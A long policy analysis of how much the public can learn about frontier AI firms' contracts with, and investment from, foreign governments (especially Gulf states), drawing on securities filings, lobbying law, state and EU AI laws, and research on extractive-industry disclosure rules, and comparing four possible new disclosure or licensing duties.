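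Anthropic's share offering is a good test of these rules because the company has Gulf investors and government customers. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, or Form S-1, to the SEC. Potential investors therefore could not read it during the dispute over Fable 5 that month. A company that submits its draft confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic published a version on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

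The public filing ran to 335 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Press accounts of it say that no Gulf investor reaches 5%, which is unsurprising given Anthropic's size. Based on figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so a 5% stake would have cost roughly $55 billion. The Qatar Investment Authority, which manages a little over $580 billion, would have to put almost a tenth of its money into Anthropic before the rule applied.

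The public knows about Gulf money in Anthropic mostly from announcements and leaks. Darasha reported in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that Qatar's fund invested in September 2025, in February 2026 and again in the $65 billion round that followed. Maceda noted in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* that the fund had confirmed its first investment without giving the amount. Anthropic named MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, among the co-leaders of its February round.

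In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of nearly 8% in Anthropic, and an Emirati company, ATIC Third International Investment, bought most of it for about $500 million. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which relays a WIRED report, adds that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money at the time on national-security grounds. In a 2025 memo to staff, chief executive Dario Amodei defended seeking Gulf investment, provided it was purely financial and gave the investors no leverage, but conceded that it would probably enrich dictators.

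The prospectus provides some support for the claim about leverage. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. A Gulf fund could not outvote the founders. It could still have informal influence if Anthropic expected to need its money again, and that influence would not appear in an ownership table.

The founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus gives a fair amount of detail about government customers. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) quotes a passage listing work for the US government, many American states and "U.S. allies", with uses including child services, social security, cybersecurity and intelligence collection. The passage doesn't name the allies or match them to the uses, so a reader can't tell whether an allied spy agency or only an American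 one uses Claude to collect intelligence. Nor are allies necessarily democracies, as the UAE's position shows. In the same letter, the founders warn that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and they commit the company to working with "free societies".

The accounting rule on large customers adds almost nothing here. No customer brought in more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together brought in about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue in that period was $33.24 billion, so a single foreign government could have spent about $3.3 billion without exceeding the 10% threshold. Press accounts put all government contracts below 1% of revenue, which would be no more than about $330 million over the same nine months. That sum may matter little to an investor, but it could buy a ministry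 a great deal of model use.

Anthropic warns investors that government actions, and officials' attitudes to the company, could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the warning on 2 October, more than three weeks before the public filing. The filing also covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such risk warnings concern what governments might do to Anthropic, and companies do not use them to explain how governments use their products.

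The disclosure rules worked much better for contracts with suppliers. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on cloud computing from Google, at least $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic had to disclose these commitments because contracts of that size clearly matter to investors.

A deal can also become public through the other party's disclosures. Anthropic's reported contract to buy computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month surfaced in a SpaceX filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a broker in private-company shares. But ministries don't usually report their purchases to the SEC. European governments must publish notices of large public contracts, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, but a ministry in an authoritarian country may publish nothing.

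OpenAI has no prospectus to compare. Hindustan Times reported in October that the company had postponed its listing until 2027. A private company that raises money under the usual exemption files only a short form giving the amount and the number of investors, not their names. OpenAI can therefore decide how much to reveal about Stargate UAE, except where a partner such as Oracle or Nvidia has to report its own part. Anthropic must report any business with Iran starting with its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027.

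### The public

Lobbyists for foreign governments have to disclose far more than companies that sell to those governments. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, anyone who tries to influence US policy or public opinion at a foreign government's request must register with the Justice Department. So must anyone who represents that government's interests to US officials. Registrants file their contracts, and every six months they report their payments and activities. The department puts these filings online, so anyone can look up what the UAE pays its lobbyists in Washington.

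The act exempts private, non-political activity that furthers genuine trade or commerce. A ministry's purchase of an AI model is ordinary trade, so an AI firm can customise the model, train officials and run the service without registering.

It is harder to say whether FARA covers lobbying for chip licences. OpenAI has its own commercial reasons to want chips approved for Abu Dhabi, and FARA also exempts activity that does not mainly serve a foreign interest. That exemption might not apply if Emirati officials asked the firm to press Washington for a policy change and directed how it did so. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two situations apart, because the firm itself initially decides whether it has to register. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only in cases resembling traditional espionage.

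Companies that lobby on their own behalf instead report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act what they spent each quarter, which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted. On the registration form filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, they also report any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the company, largely controls or finances its activities, or is an affiliate with a direct interest in the outcome of the lobbying. A Gulf fund that owns a few per cent of an AI firm would probably not meet any of these tests.

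### State and European AI laws

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws specifically about advanced AI models. These laws focus on what a model might do and contain little about who buys it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

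The framework has to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but if the developer chooses to send the weights to a foreign ministry, the transfer is authorised. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer therefore might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service stole its model.

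New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow the California law closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The largest developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers ownership, so a major foreign shareholder could appear in it, but it does not cover contracts with foreign governments.

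Two US House members are working on a bill that would set a federal minimum for safeguards. Kasanmascheff reported that the revised outline, published on 19 November, would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer must notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk. The documentation covers how the developer distributes the model, but not who the developer's customers or owners are. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

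One provision does deal with government customers. Once the act's rules on high-risk systems apply, public authorities in the EU will have to register their use of those systems in a database. Most of the database will be public, but police and migration entries will not. If an American firm sells a high-risk system to a German benefits agency, this could be the first legal duty anywhere that makes the agency's use of it public. The duty falls on the agency, and ministries outside the EU have no equivalent duty.

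### What an outsider can learn

The table covers a case in which a publicly traded American AI firm has sold a general-purpose model to a ministry in a Gulf state, and a fund from the same state owns shares in the firm. If the firm were private, almost all the entries in the middle column that depend on securities law would no longer apply.

| Question | What an outsider can learn | What the outsider usually cannot learn |
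|---|---|---|
| Does the contract exist? | Yes, if it is material to investors or one side announces it | Whether there are routine contracts with other ministries |
| How much is it worth? | The amount, if that government brings in at least 10% of revenue | Smaller amounts, and the government's name even above 10% |
| Did the ministry get weights or only an account? | Only what the firm or the ministry chooses to announce | Whether the ministry holds a copy it can run by itself |
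| Did the firm send chips? | Published exemptions, and totals that the Commerce Department announces | The application, the licence conditions and what officials checked |
| What does the ministry use the model for? | The firm's published usage policy | Actual uses, and any exceptions the firm has agreed to |
| How much of the firm does the state fund own? | A voting stake above 5%, and smaller ones if the fund files quarterly lists | Smaller stakes held by funds that do not file |
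| Did the firm lobby for the deal in Washington? | Its spending, the issues and the agencies it contacted | What the ministry asked it to say, unless somebody registers under FARA |
| Did Congress know beforehand? | Yes, if it was a large sale of arms or defence services | Whether a committee asked for the licensing file in confidence |

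## Whether disclosure has changed how companies deal with governments

An outsider who could fill in the right-hand column of that table would know far more about AI firms' government contracts, but the firms might carry on exactly as before. A disclosure duty changes a company's conduct through a chain of four steps:

1. The company makes an accurate and specific report.
2. Somebody reads it.
3. That reader can impose a cost, for example by selling the company's shares, boycotting its products or opening an investigation.
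4. The company changes its conduct to avoid the cost.

A company that expects trouble may change before anyone complains, so researchers sometimes see the new conduct without seeing what the readers did.

The best evidence comes from oil, gas and mining. Much of it concerns the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial regulation law that also set separate disclosure rules for payments to governments, mine safety and minerals from conflict zones.

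### Payments to host governments

An oil company negotiating with a foreign ministry is the closest parallel to an AI firm doing the same. Both deal with officials, often in authoritarian countries, on terms the public rarely sees. Campaigners suspect that some oil companies bribe officials to accept lower royalties or use their expertise to avoid payments legally. *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Healy and Serafeim) found that companies seldom volunteer figures on what they pay governments.

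Between 2014 and 2017, Canada and many European countries began requiring listed and large unlisted companies to publish what they pay foreign governments each year. Companies must break the payments down by the institution that received the money, the project and the type of payment.

Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment*, tested whether these laws changed what companies paid. He took payment figures for the years before and after the laws from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, whose member countries publish the total each company pays them. His data cover 13 host countries from 2010 to 2016. Because the laws took effect at different times, he could compare companies that had started reporting with companies that did not have to report but extracted the same kind of resource in the same country and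 year. The companies that never had to report had neither a headquarters nor a listing in Europe or Canada.

Reporting companies' payments, measured against their total assets, rose by about 12% relative to those of non-reporting companies. The two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosure laws, which makes another cause less likely.

Rauter thinks the companies paid more because they feared for their reputations. Payments rose more among companies that activist groups had already targeted and among those the business press covered heavily. The rise was about three times as large in the most corrupt host countries as elsewhere, and the public is most likely to suspect low payments in those countries. These tests are indirect, because he did not observe a report leading to a boycott or a sale of shares.

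The laws also had drawbacks. Reporting companies' new investment in host countries fell by 28% relative to their competitors'. They probably cut investment by less than that, because their competitors invested more at the same time, which also widened the gap. Companies that had to report also became about 10 percentage points less likely to bid in African licence auctions. The total number of bids stayed the same, so other companies had taken their place. Average output per well was about 3.5 percentage points lower after a licence passed to a non-reporting company than after it passed to a reporting one. Rauter blames these effects more on the laws' uneven coverage than on disclosure itself.

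Estimates differ on how investors expected the disclosure laws to affect companies' value. Rauter calculated that reporting companies lost 2.8% of their market value around events that made the laws more likely to pass. Linder and Marbuah (2019) studied the Canadian law alone and found no systematic fall in share prices.

The laws aimed to get more money to host governments, and the 12% rise is a success by that measure. It does not show that the money reached the population, and extra revenue may simply strengthen an authoritarian government. Research on bribery comes closer to measuring local benefits. *Reversing the Resource Curse* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) examines African communities near extraction sites after the United States stepped up enforcement of its foreign-bribery law in the mid-2000s. Economic activity within 10 kilometres of a site, measured by the brightness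 of lights at night, rose by 14%. That law bans bribery and prosecutors punish it directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading a report.

### The weaker American payment rule

Congress ordered a similar rule in section 1504 of Dodd-Frank, before Europe and Canada passed their laws, but American companies filed their first reports only in 2024. A court vacated the SEC's 2012 version, and Congress rejected the 2016 version. The SEC adopted its third version in December 2020, as Ropes & Gray's *The SEC’s New Resource Extraction Payment Disclosure Rules* (2021) notes. An agency may not reissue a rule in substantially the same form after Congress has rejected it, so the SEC had to change the rule, and it mostly loosened the requirements.

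Journal of Accountancy's *SEC rules require extraction companies to disclose payments* lists the rule's main features. The rule defines a "project" so broadly that a company can combine its payments across a whole province or state. It exempts smaller companies, many recently listed ones, and companies whose existing contracts or host country's laws prohibit the disclosure. A government could therefore keep its oil revenue secret by prohibiting disclosure, although the exemption has conditions.

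The broad definition makes the first step, noticing a suspicious payment, harder. Readers of the European reports can notice a suspiciously low payment for one oil field, but if a company adds ten fields together, the total hides the low payment. Lee (2020), an SEC commissioner who opposed the rule, made this objection when the commission adopted the rule. Roisman (2020), who supported it, thought it met the statute's requirements at less cost to companies and hoped that Congress would stop using securities disclosure for social policy.

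Companies also face less liability for errors, because they "furnish" these reports to the SEC instead of filing them. Covington's *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024) explains that this removes one ground for suing over false statements but leaves the general ban on fraud in place.

Companies had to file reports for the 2025 financial year by 28 September 2026, according to Gibson Dunn. At most three rounds of reports therefore exist, too few to show whether the American rule has changed anything. Oxfam America points out that readers can now compare what governments earn from fossil-fuel projects with the damage the projects cause.

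### Mine safety and the effect of prominence

A mine-safety disclosure rule offers a rare chance to separate the effect of making information prominent from the effect of releasing new information, though it has little to do with foreign governments. After an accident killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress passed section 1503 of Dodd-Frank, which requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety violations in their financial reports. Investors could already look up the violations, because the federal mine-safety agency published inspection results on its website, typically within 24 hours.

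*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. At the registered companies' mines, citations for violations fell by about 11% per inspection hour and injuries fell by 13%, relative to the others. But coal mines produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. These figures come from the working paper. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary of the 2017 published version, describes the same three effects without percentages.

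Investors' response to disclosure is easier to see here than in the oil industry. When inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must file a separate notice with the SEC within four business days. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around these notices. Mutual funds reduced their holdings in a company in quarters when it filed a notice, and funds committed to socially responsible investment reduced theirs the most. Investors reacted more strongly to a violation in a notice than to one that appeared only on the agency's website.

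Public anger after the disaster might have pushed listed companies to improve anyway, especially since the owner of Upper Big Branch was itself listed. The researchers tested this by looking at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents and applied to every mine. Mines owned by listed companies had responded to that law in the same way as other mines. This makes the financial reports the likelier cause, though the comparison can't rule out something peculiar to 2010.

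### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of Dodd-Frank has a more ambitious goal: Congress hoped that disclosure would cut off some of the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo take from the mining of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Listed companies that need these metals for their products must ask where the metals came from. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate further and report what it did. Several tiers of suppliers, a smelter and a string of traders may stand between a phone maker and the mine.

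The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of 100 reports from 2023. An estimated 62% of the companies that had investigated could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and none could rule it out, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The figure for the previous year was 53%, according to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The share of companies that reached some conclusion in their preliminary inquiry did rise, from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023. But even a company that traces its tin to Congo may not know whether an armed group taxed the mine.

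The duty changed how some companies buy. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov, Han and others, 2024) found that companies sourced more responsibly when the public paid more attention to the reports. Demand also rose for metal from certified smelters.

GAO found no evidence that the law reduced violence in eastern Congo. It used monthly data from 2004 to 2022 to compare the territories that the law was likely to affect most with other territories in the east. Violence spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the estimated chance of a violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than in the six years before the law. Gold is easier to smuggle than the other three metals, and much of it goes to jewellery markets in Asia and the Middle East that the SEC's rule does not cover. This gave armed groups a reason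 to move from tin and tantalum mines to gold mines.

These estimates probably combine the effects of the American law and a Congolese mining ban. The Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, shortly after Congress passed the law, and GAO counted those provinces among the most affected territories. Some of the harm may have come from the ban, although the ban may have been a reaction to the law. The SEC disputed parts of the analysis, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the result. GAO reports that Baik et al. found more mixed results on conflict. After companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

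Together, the studies provide stronger support for the view that disclosure moved violence towards gold-mining areas than for any exact estimate of the effect. Experts told GAO they would not have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, because armed groups also tax roads, crops and timber.

### The compelled-speech ruling

The original conflict-minerals rule required some companies to state, in their reports and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, sued. In April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule but held that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. A divided panel reached the same result on rehearing in 2015.

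The government may generally require companies to disclose plain facts about what they sell. The majority thought this label went further because it made a company tell customers that its products were morally tainted by a war. The court also suggested less intrusive methods, such as letting companies describe their products in their own words or having the government publish its own list.

Although the ruling concerned only one phrase, SEC staff responded by announcing that companies need not label their products at all, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free, according to GAO. In 2017 the staff went further, saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the description of their investigations. The commission can still enforce the full rule, but Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026)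 confirms that this relief remained in effect nine years later.

A duty to report the recipient and amount of a payment is easier to defend constitutionally than a duty to attach a moral label. Both face political opposition. The SEC argued that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" when it proposed rescinding its climate-disclosure rules in May 2026 (SEC, 2026). But Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank provisions on minerals and mine safety to influence corporate behaviour. A House bill would repeal section 1502, the conflict-minerals provision, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules*.

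### Business with Iran

None of these studies tests section 13(r), the duty to report business with Iran, so the evidence for it is thinner. As written, it ties disclosure to consequences more strongly than the other rules do, because a report requires the president to open an investigation.

The effect of section 13(r)'s disclosure duty would be hard to isolate. The 2012 law that created it also extended US sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil the same year. A company that left Iran in 2013 had stronger reasons to go than having to disclose its business there. The duty also mostly covers business with countries and organisations that the United States already penalises companies for dealing with. Even good evidence that it worked would therefore be of little help in predicting the effect of disclosing lawful sales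 to a friendly authoritarian state.

### Why some duties worked and others failed

Disclosure worked best when outsiders could check the report and the company could fix the problem itself. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and the mine's owner can repair whatever they find. Audit firms review the European payment reports. But a phone maker depends heavily on what its suppliers say about their minerals, and it cannot control a militia at the other end of its supply chain.

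The reports also needed readers. The mine-safety agency had published its records since 2000, but in 2015 its website ranked only about 54,500th among American sites. Outsiders also had trouble combining the records of individual mines into one for the whole company. Few people used the information until it appeared in financial reports for investors. The European payment reports had more organised readers. Global Witness, a campaign group, wrote a handbook on finding suspicious payments in them and trained journalists and activists to use it.

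Some reports failed because they used standard wording that revealed little. In 2023 an estimated 97% of companies filing on conflict minerals said they had inquired about the origin of their metals, and many described the inquiry in similar terms. A company can satisfy such a duty by describing its procedures while revealing almost nothing about its purchases. The law also does not penalise a company that finds it has been funding an armed group, as long as it reports this. Industry representatives told GAO in 2023 that some companies might be filing incomplete reports, or none, because they did not expect the SEC to act.

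Companies can also respond by leaving. The Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump in June to end or waive the conflict-minerals rule, arguing that it had driven American companies out of central Africa to China's advantage. They quoted a Rwandan mining minister who had complained in 2015 testimony of an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. His government had an interest in looser rules, since smugglers take Congolese minerals through Rwanda. Rauter's licence data are better evidence of the same problem, though they concern a different industry and law.

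Wider coverage would reduce this effect. The French oil company Total asked the SEC in 2020 to impose the European requirements on American companies, complaining that the difference put European companies at a disadvantage. But a common Western rule would still leave out many competitors, including state-owned companies that sell no shares in the West. Companies that care most about their reputations are the most likely to withdraw, and a government that dislikes scrutiny can replace them with companies that face none.

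## What stronger duties would change in frontier firms' dealings with foreign governments

Frontier AI firms already publish policies on how they deal with foreign governments, although no law requires it. A new duty would matter only where it led a firm to do something it does not already do under these policies.

### What the firms have promised

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered to help build data centres in the partner's country, supply citizens with a customised ChatGPT and put money into a national start-up fund. In return, the partner would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI said it wanted to spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI "to amass control".

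That definition concerns how a government uses AI, not how it came to power. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names the UAE, which is not a democracy, as the programme's first partner.

The security conditions that OpenAI published the same month deal mainly with theft and leaks. Under them, nobody gets access to OpenAI's models or systems without the company's approval. OpenAI also assesses each new model before deploying it, because some may be too dangerous for certain sites. The conditions do not limit what the host government does with a model's answers.

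In July 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade legal oversight. OpenAI conceded in the principles that some important US allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". An ally's strategic importance would count in its favour, but OpenAI would also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular project.

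OpenAI did not say how the UAE fares under this test. It named the governments that had recently joined its trusted-access programme for cyber defence: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. Freedom House rates all eight Free.

Anthropic now accepts Gulf investment, which it had first ruled out on national-security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In a July 2025 memo, Amodei told staff that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the memo with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX now owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI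 and xAI.

Anthropic became stricter towards China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, if companies from China or another unsupported region own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Anthropic's models to train their own. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI had begun blocking traffic from there in 2024, but Anthropic's policy was new in judging customers by their owners instead of their location.

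The announcement came on 4 September 2025, a day after Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported that Qatar's sovereign fund had put money into the company. Anthropic could defend both decisions, because owning a minority stake does not in itself let an investor query a model, and the firm had said it feared Chinese intelligence. But its policy is stricter about China than about authoritarian governments in general.

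The other large developers have also changed course. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 the company exempted US national-security agencies, and later allied governments. In November 2025 xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre with the Saudi company Humain and a plan to make its Grok model available across Saudi Arabia.

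### Who can enforce the promises

| Policy | Who can enforce it | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's national-security principles | OpenAI, or a customer's counterpart if a contract repeats them | Published in July 2026 as an "evolution" of its approach |
| Anthropic's refusal of Gulf investment | Nobody | Abandoned by July 2025 |
| Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned customers | Anthropic, by closing accounts | Added to its terms in September 2025 |
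| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Nobody | Removed in February 2025 |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Meta, as the licensor | Exceptions since November 2024 |
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft, by ending the service | Applied to an Israeli military unit in September 2025 |

Terms of service give a firm rights against its customers but do not oblige it to enforce those rights. A US regulator could treat a knowingly false promise to the public as a deceptive practice, and shareholders of a listed company could sue over one that misled them. Neither could normally stop a firm from announcing a new policy and then following it.

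The best evidence that a firm will sometimes act against a government customer is Microsoft's decision to cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It did so after the Guardian reported that the military had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it could not have obtained the newspaper's information itself because it does not read customers' data. A firm would be even less likely to notice abuse if its model ran in a ministry's own building.

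Contracts can be firmer. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that its agreement with the Pentagon limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. Technical filters and OpenAI staff working alongside the Pentagon support these limits. If the company finds a breach, it will "work with the Department to remediate", which leaves the two parties to settle the matter themselves.

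OpenAI also plans to build a body of "case law" as it applies its principles to particular deals. It will share these precedents with its employees, but it promises to tell the public only about any resulting changes to the principles, so outsiders won't know how it decided individual deals.

### Four possible duties

A legislature could require more in several ways. For comparison, each option here would cover a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, the same two figures California's SB 53 uses. A "foreign government" would include ministries, armed forces, sovereign funds and the companies they control. Otherwise a ministry could buy through a state-controlled company such as the UAE's G42 and avoid the duty.

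A public register would list every contract with a foreign government worth more than $1 million. Within 30 days of signing, the firm would publish the buyer's name, the contract's value within a broad band, the main uses and any safeguards it had relaxed. It would also state whether the buyer was getting the model's weights, a dedicated copy of the model or an ordinary account, and whether the same state owned shares in the firm. This design follows the payment reports that European oil companies publish.

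Under **confidential advance notice**, the firm would send a regulator the contract, the security plan and a description of any customised training 30 days before delivery. The regulator could ask questions but would need a separate legal power to block the deal. Egan and Heim proposed a related scheme in 2023, in which cloud companies would check their customers and report high-risk ones to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies report foreign customers who train certain large models. Both proposals cover only rented computing power, so a legislature would have to extend them to models that a firm supplies directly.

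**Notice to the legislature** would require that congressional committees receive the same file, also 30 days before delivery, and would let Congress block the deal by fast-tracked joint resolution. Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would do this for chips going to certain countries. The duty described here would apply to models and to every foreign government.

A **capability licence** would require a firm to get approval before supplying weights, dedicated access or customisation for any model above a set level of ability. The closest precedent is 4E091, the repealed control on model weights, which covered neither access nor customisation. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying frontier models more generally in 2023.

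The difficult part of designing a capability licence is setting the threshold. Regulators can easily measure the computing power used in training, but it is a poor guide to ability, because a smaller model trained on a larger model's answers can match the larger one in some tasks. Tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but the results depend on who runs them, and customised training may later give a model abilities it lacked when tested. A workable rule could use computing power to decide which models the government tests, and the test results to decide which ones need a licence.

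Congress would have to pass a statute to create the register or give itself a fast-track vote. BIS could probably restore the licence requirement for weights under existing law, but a licence requirement for access would have a clearer legal basis if Congress first passed the Remote Access Security Act.

### A Gulf deal under each duty

Suppose a Gulf ministry agrees to pay an American firm $300 million over three years for a customised model. The firm will train the model further on the local dialect, laws and government files, then install it on servers that a state-controlled company owns in the capital. The state's sovereign fund also buys 1% of the firm for $5 billion, without a board seat. Both sides say the investment and the contract are separate.

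The example resembles a real project. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government's own use. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would express political views consistent with the monarchy's. Four months earlier, MGX had bought shares in OpenAI in a sale that valued it at $500 billion.

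On the day of that report, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set limits on such versions. Localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts", and ChatGPT will tell users when it omits something because of local law. These two promises apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a model for civil servants. A separate ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance covers every deployment.

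Under current US law, the firm in the example would probably not need a licence for the weights, and the fund's stake is too small to require disclosure under the usual 5% rule. The four duties would change what others learn as follows.

| Duty | Who learns what | When | Who can stop the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Everyone learns the buyer, price band, type of transfer, relaxed safeguards and the fund's stake | Within 30 days of signing | Nobody under this duty |
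| Confidential notice | The regulator learns the full terms, the security plan and the training changes | 30 days before delivery | Nobody under this duty, though BIS could separately require a licence by letter |
| Notice to Congress | The regulator and the committees receive the same file | 30 days before delivery | Congress, if it can pass a resolution and overcome a veto |
| Capability licence | The licensing agencies receive the file and the test results | Before delivery, with a deadline only if the statute sets one | The agencies, by refusing or attaching conditions |

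With a public register, the firm would probably still sign, because a $5 billion investment is worth some bad press and the ministry may be happy to advertise that it has a frontier model. The firm would have more reason to refuse particular clauses, such as one requiring the model to favour the ruling family, because it would have to list any relaxed safeguards. It would also be tempted to describe the uses only as "public services". The conflict-minerals reports show how little such wording can reveal, so the statute would need fixed categories that separate policing and intelligence from health and tax.

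Installing a model in a new data centre takes months, so the register entry would appear well before the ministry could use the model, and journalists and dissidents abroad would have time to object. The register is the only one of the four duties through which they would reliably learn of the deal. Human Rights Watch has had to piece together information about European surveillance exports from freedom-of-information requests. With a register, it could look up the buyer's name.

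Confidential notice would change the deal less than it might seem. OpenAI says it already talks to export control officials about its international partnerships, and other large firms have similar reasons to consult them early. A firm would expect questions about who guards the servers and whether Chinese companies can access them. It would probably add security terms in advance, knowing that BIS could otherwise send a letter. The chatbot's political line would get less attention, because the officials reading the notice would work for a government that wants good relations with the Gulf.

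A notice to Congress would reach people with different interests. A member who opposes the Gulf monarchy, or who belongs to the party out of power, could ask why the monarchy's fund was investing at the same time. Congress's formal power to block the deal is weak, as Trump showed when he vetoed resolutions against Gulf arms sales, so delay and publicity would matter more. The firm would brief committee leaders before signing, and might split the contract into smaller ones if the statute required notice only above a minimum value. Advocacy groups that worry mainly about China have supported congressional notice for chips. They might care less about a contract with a friendly monarchy, though they would want to know who else could enter the building.

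Only the capability licence could change the deal over the objections of both the firm and the president's opponents in Congress. Officials could insist that the weights stay encrypted, that an auditor can read the access logs, or that the police and intelligence services have no accounts. The firm might then offer the ministry a smaller model below the threshold, or access to a model hosted in the United States. A licence protects against theft better than any report, because the firm cannot recall weights that have left its control. Amnesty has called for a moratorium on spyware sales until governments adopt human-rights safeguards, and similar reasoning favours approval before delivery. But the licence would limit the foreign government's domestic surveillance only if Washington wanted it to, and the chip approvals for the Gulf suggest that it might not.

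A licence or waiting period could also delay updates after the first delivery. If the firm updated the model every two months and each update started a new 30-day wait, the ministry would spend about 180 days a year waiting. The encryption rules avoid this by classifying a product once and letting the company keep selling it. A model licence could likewise cover updates until a test showed that one had crossed a higher threshold.

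### Secrecy and the small number of firms

A register could expose prices and give a hostile intelligence service a list of ministries to attack. A firm could also reveal useful technical details if it had to explain how it adapted a model. Most of these risks are avoidable, because the public needs to know who bought what kind of access, not the price of each query or the address of the data centre. The technical details could go to the regulator alone.

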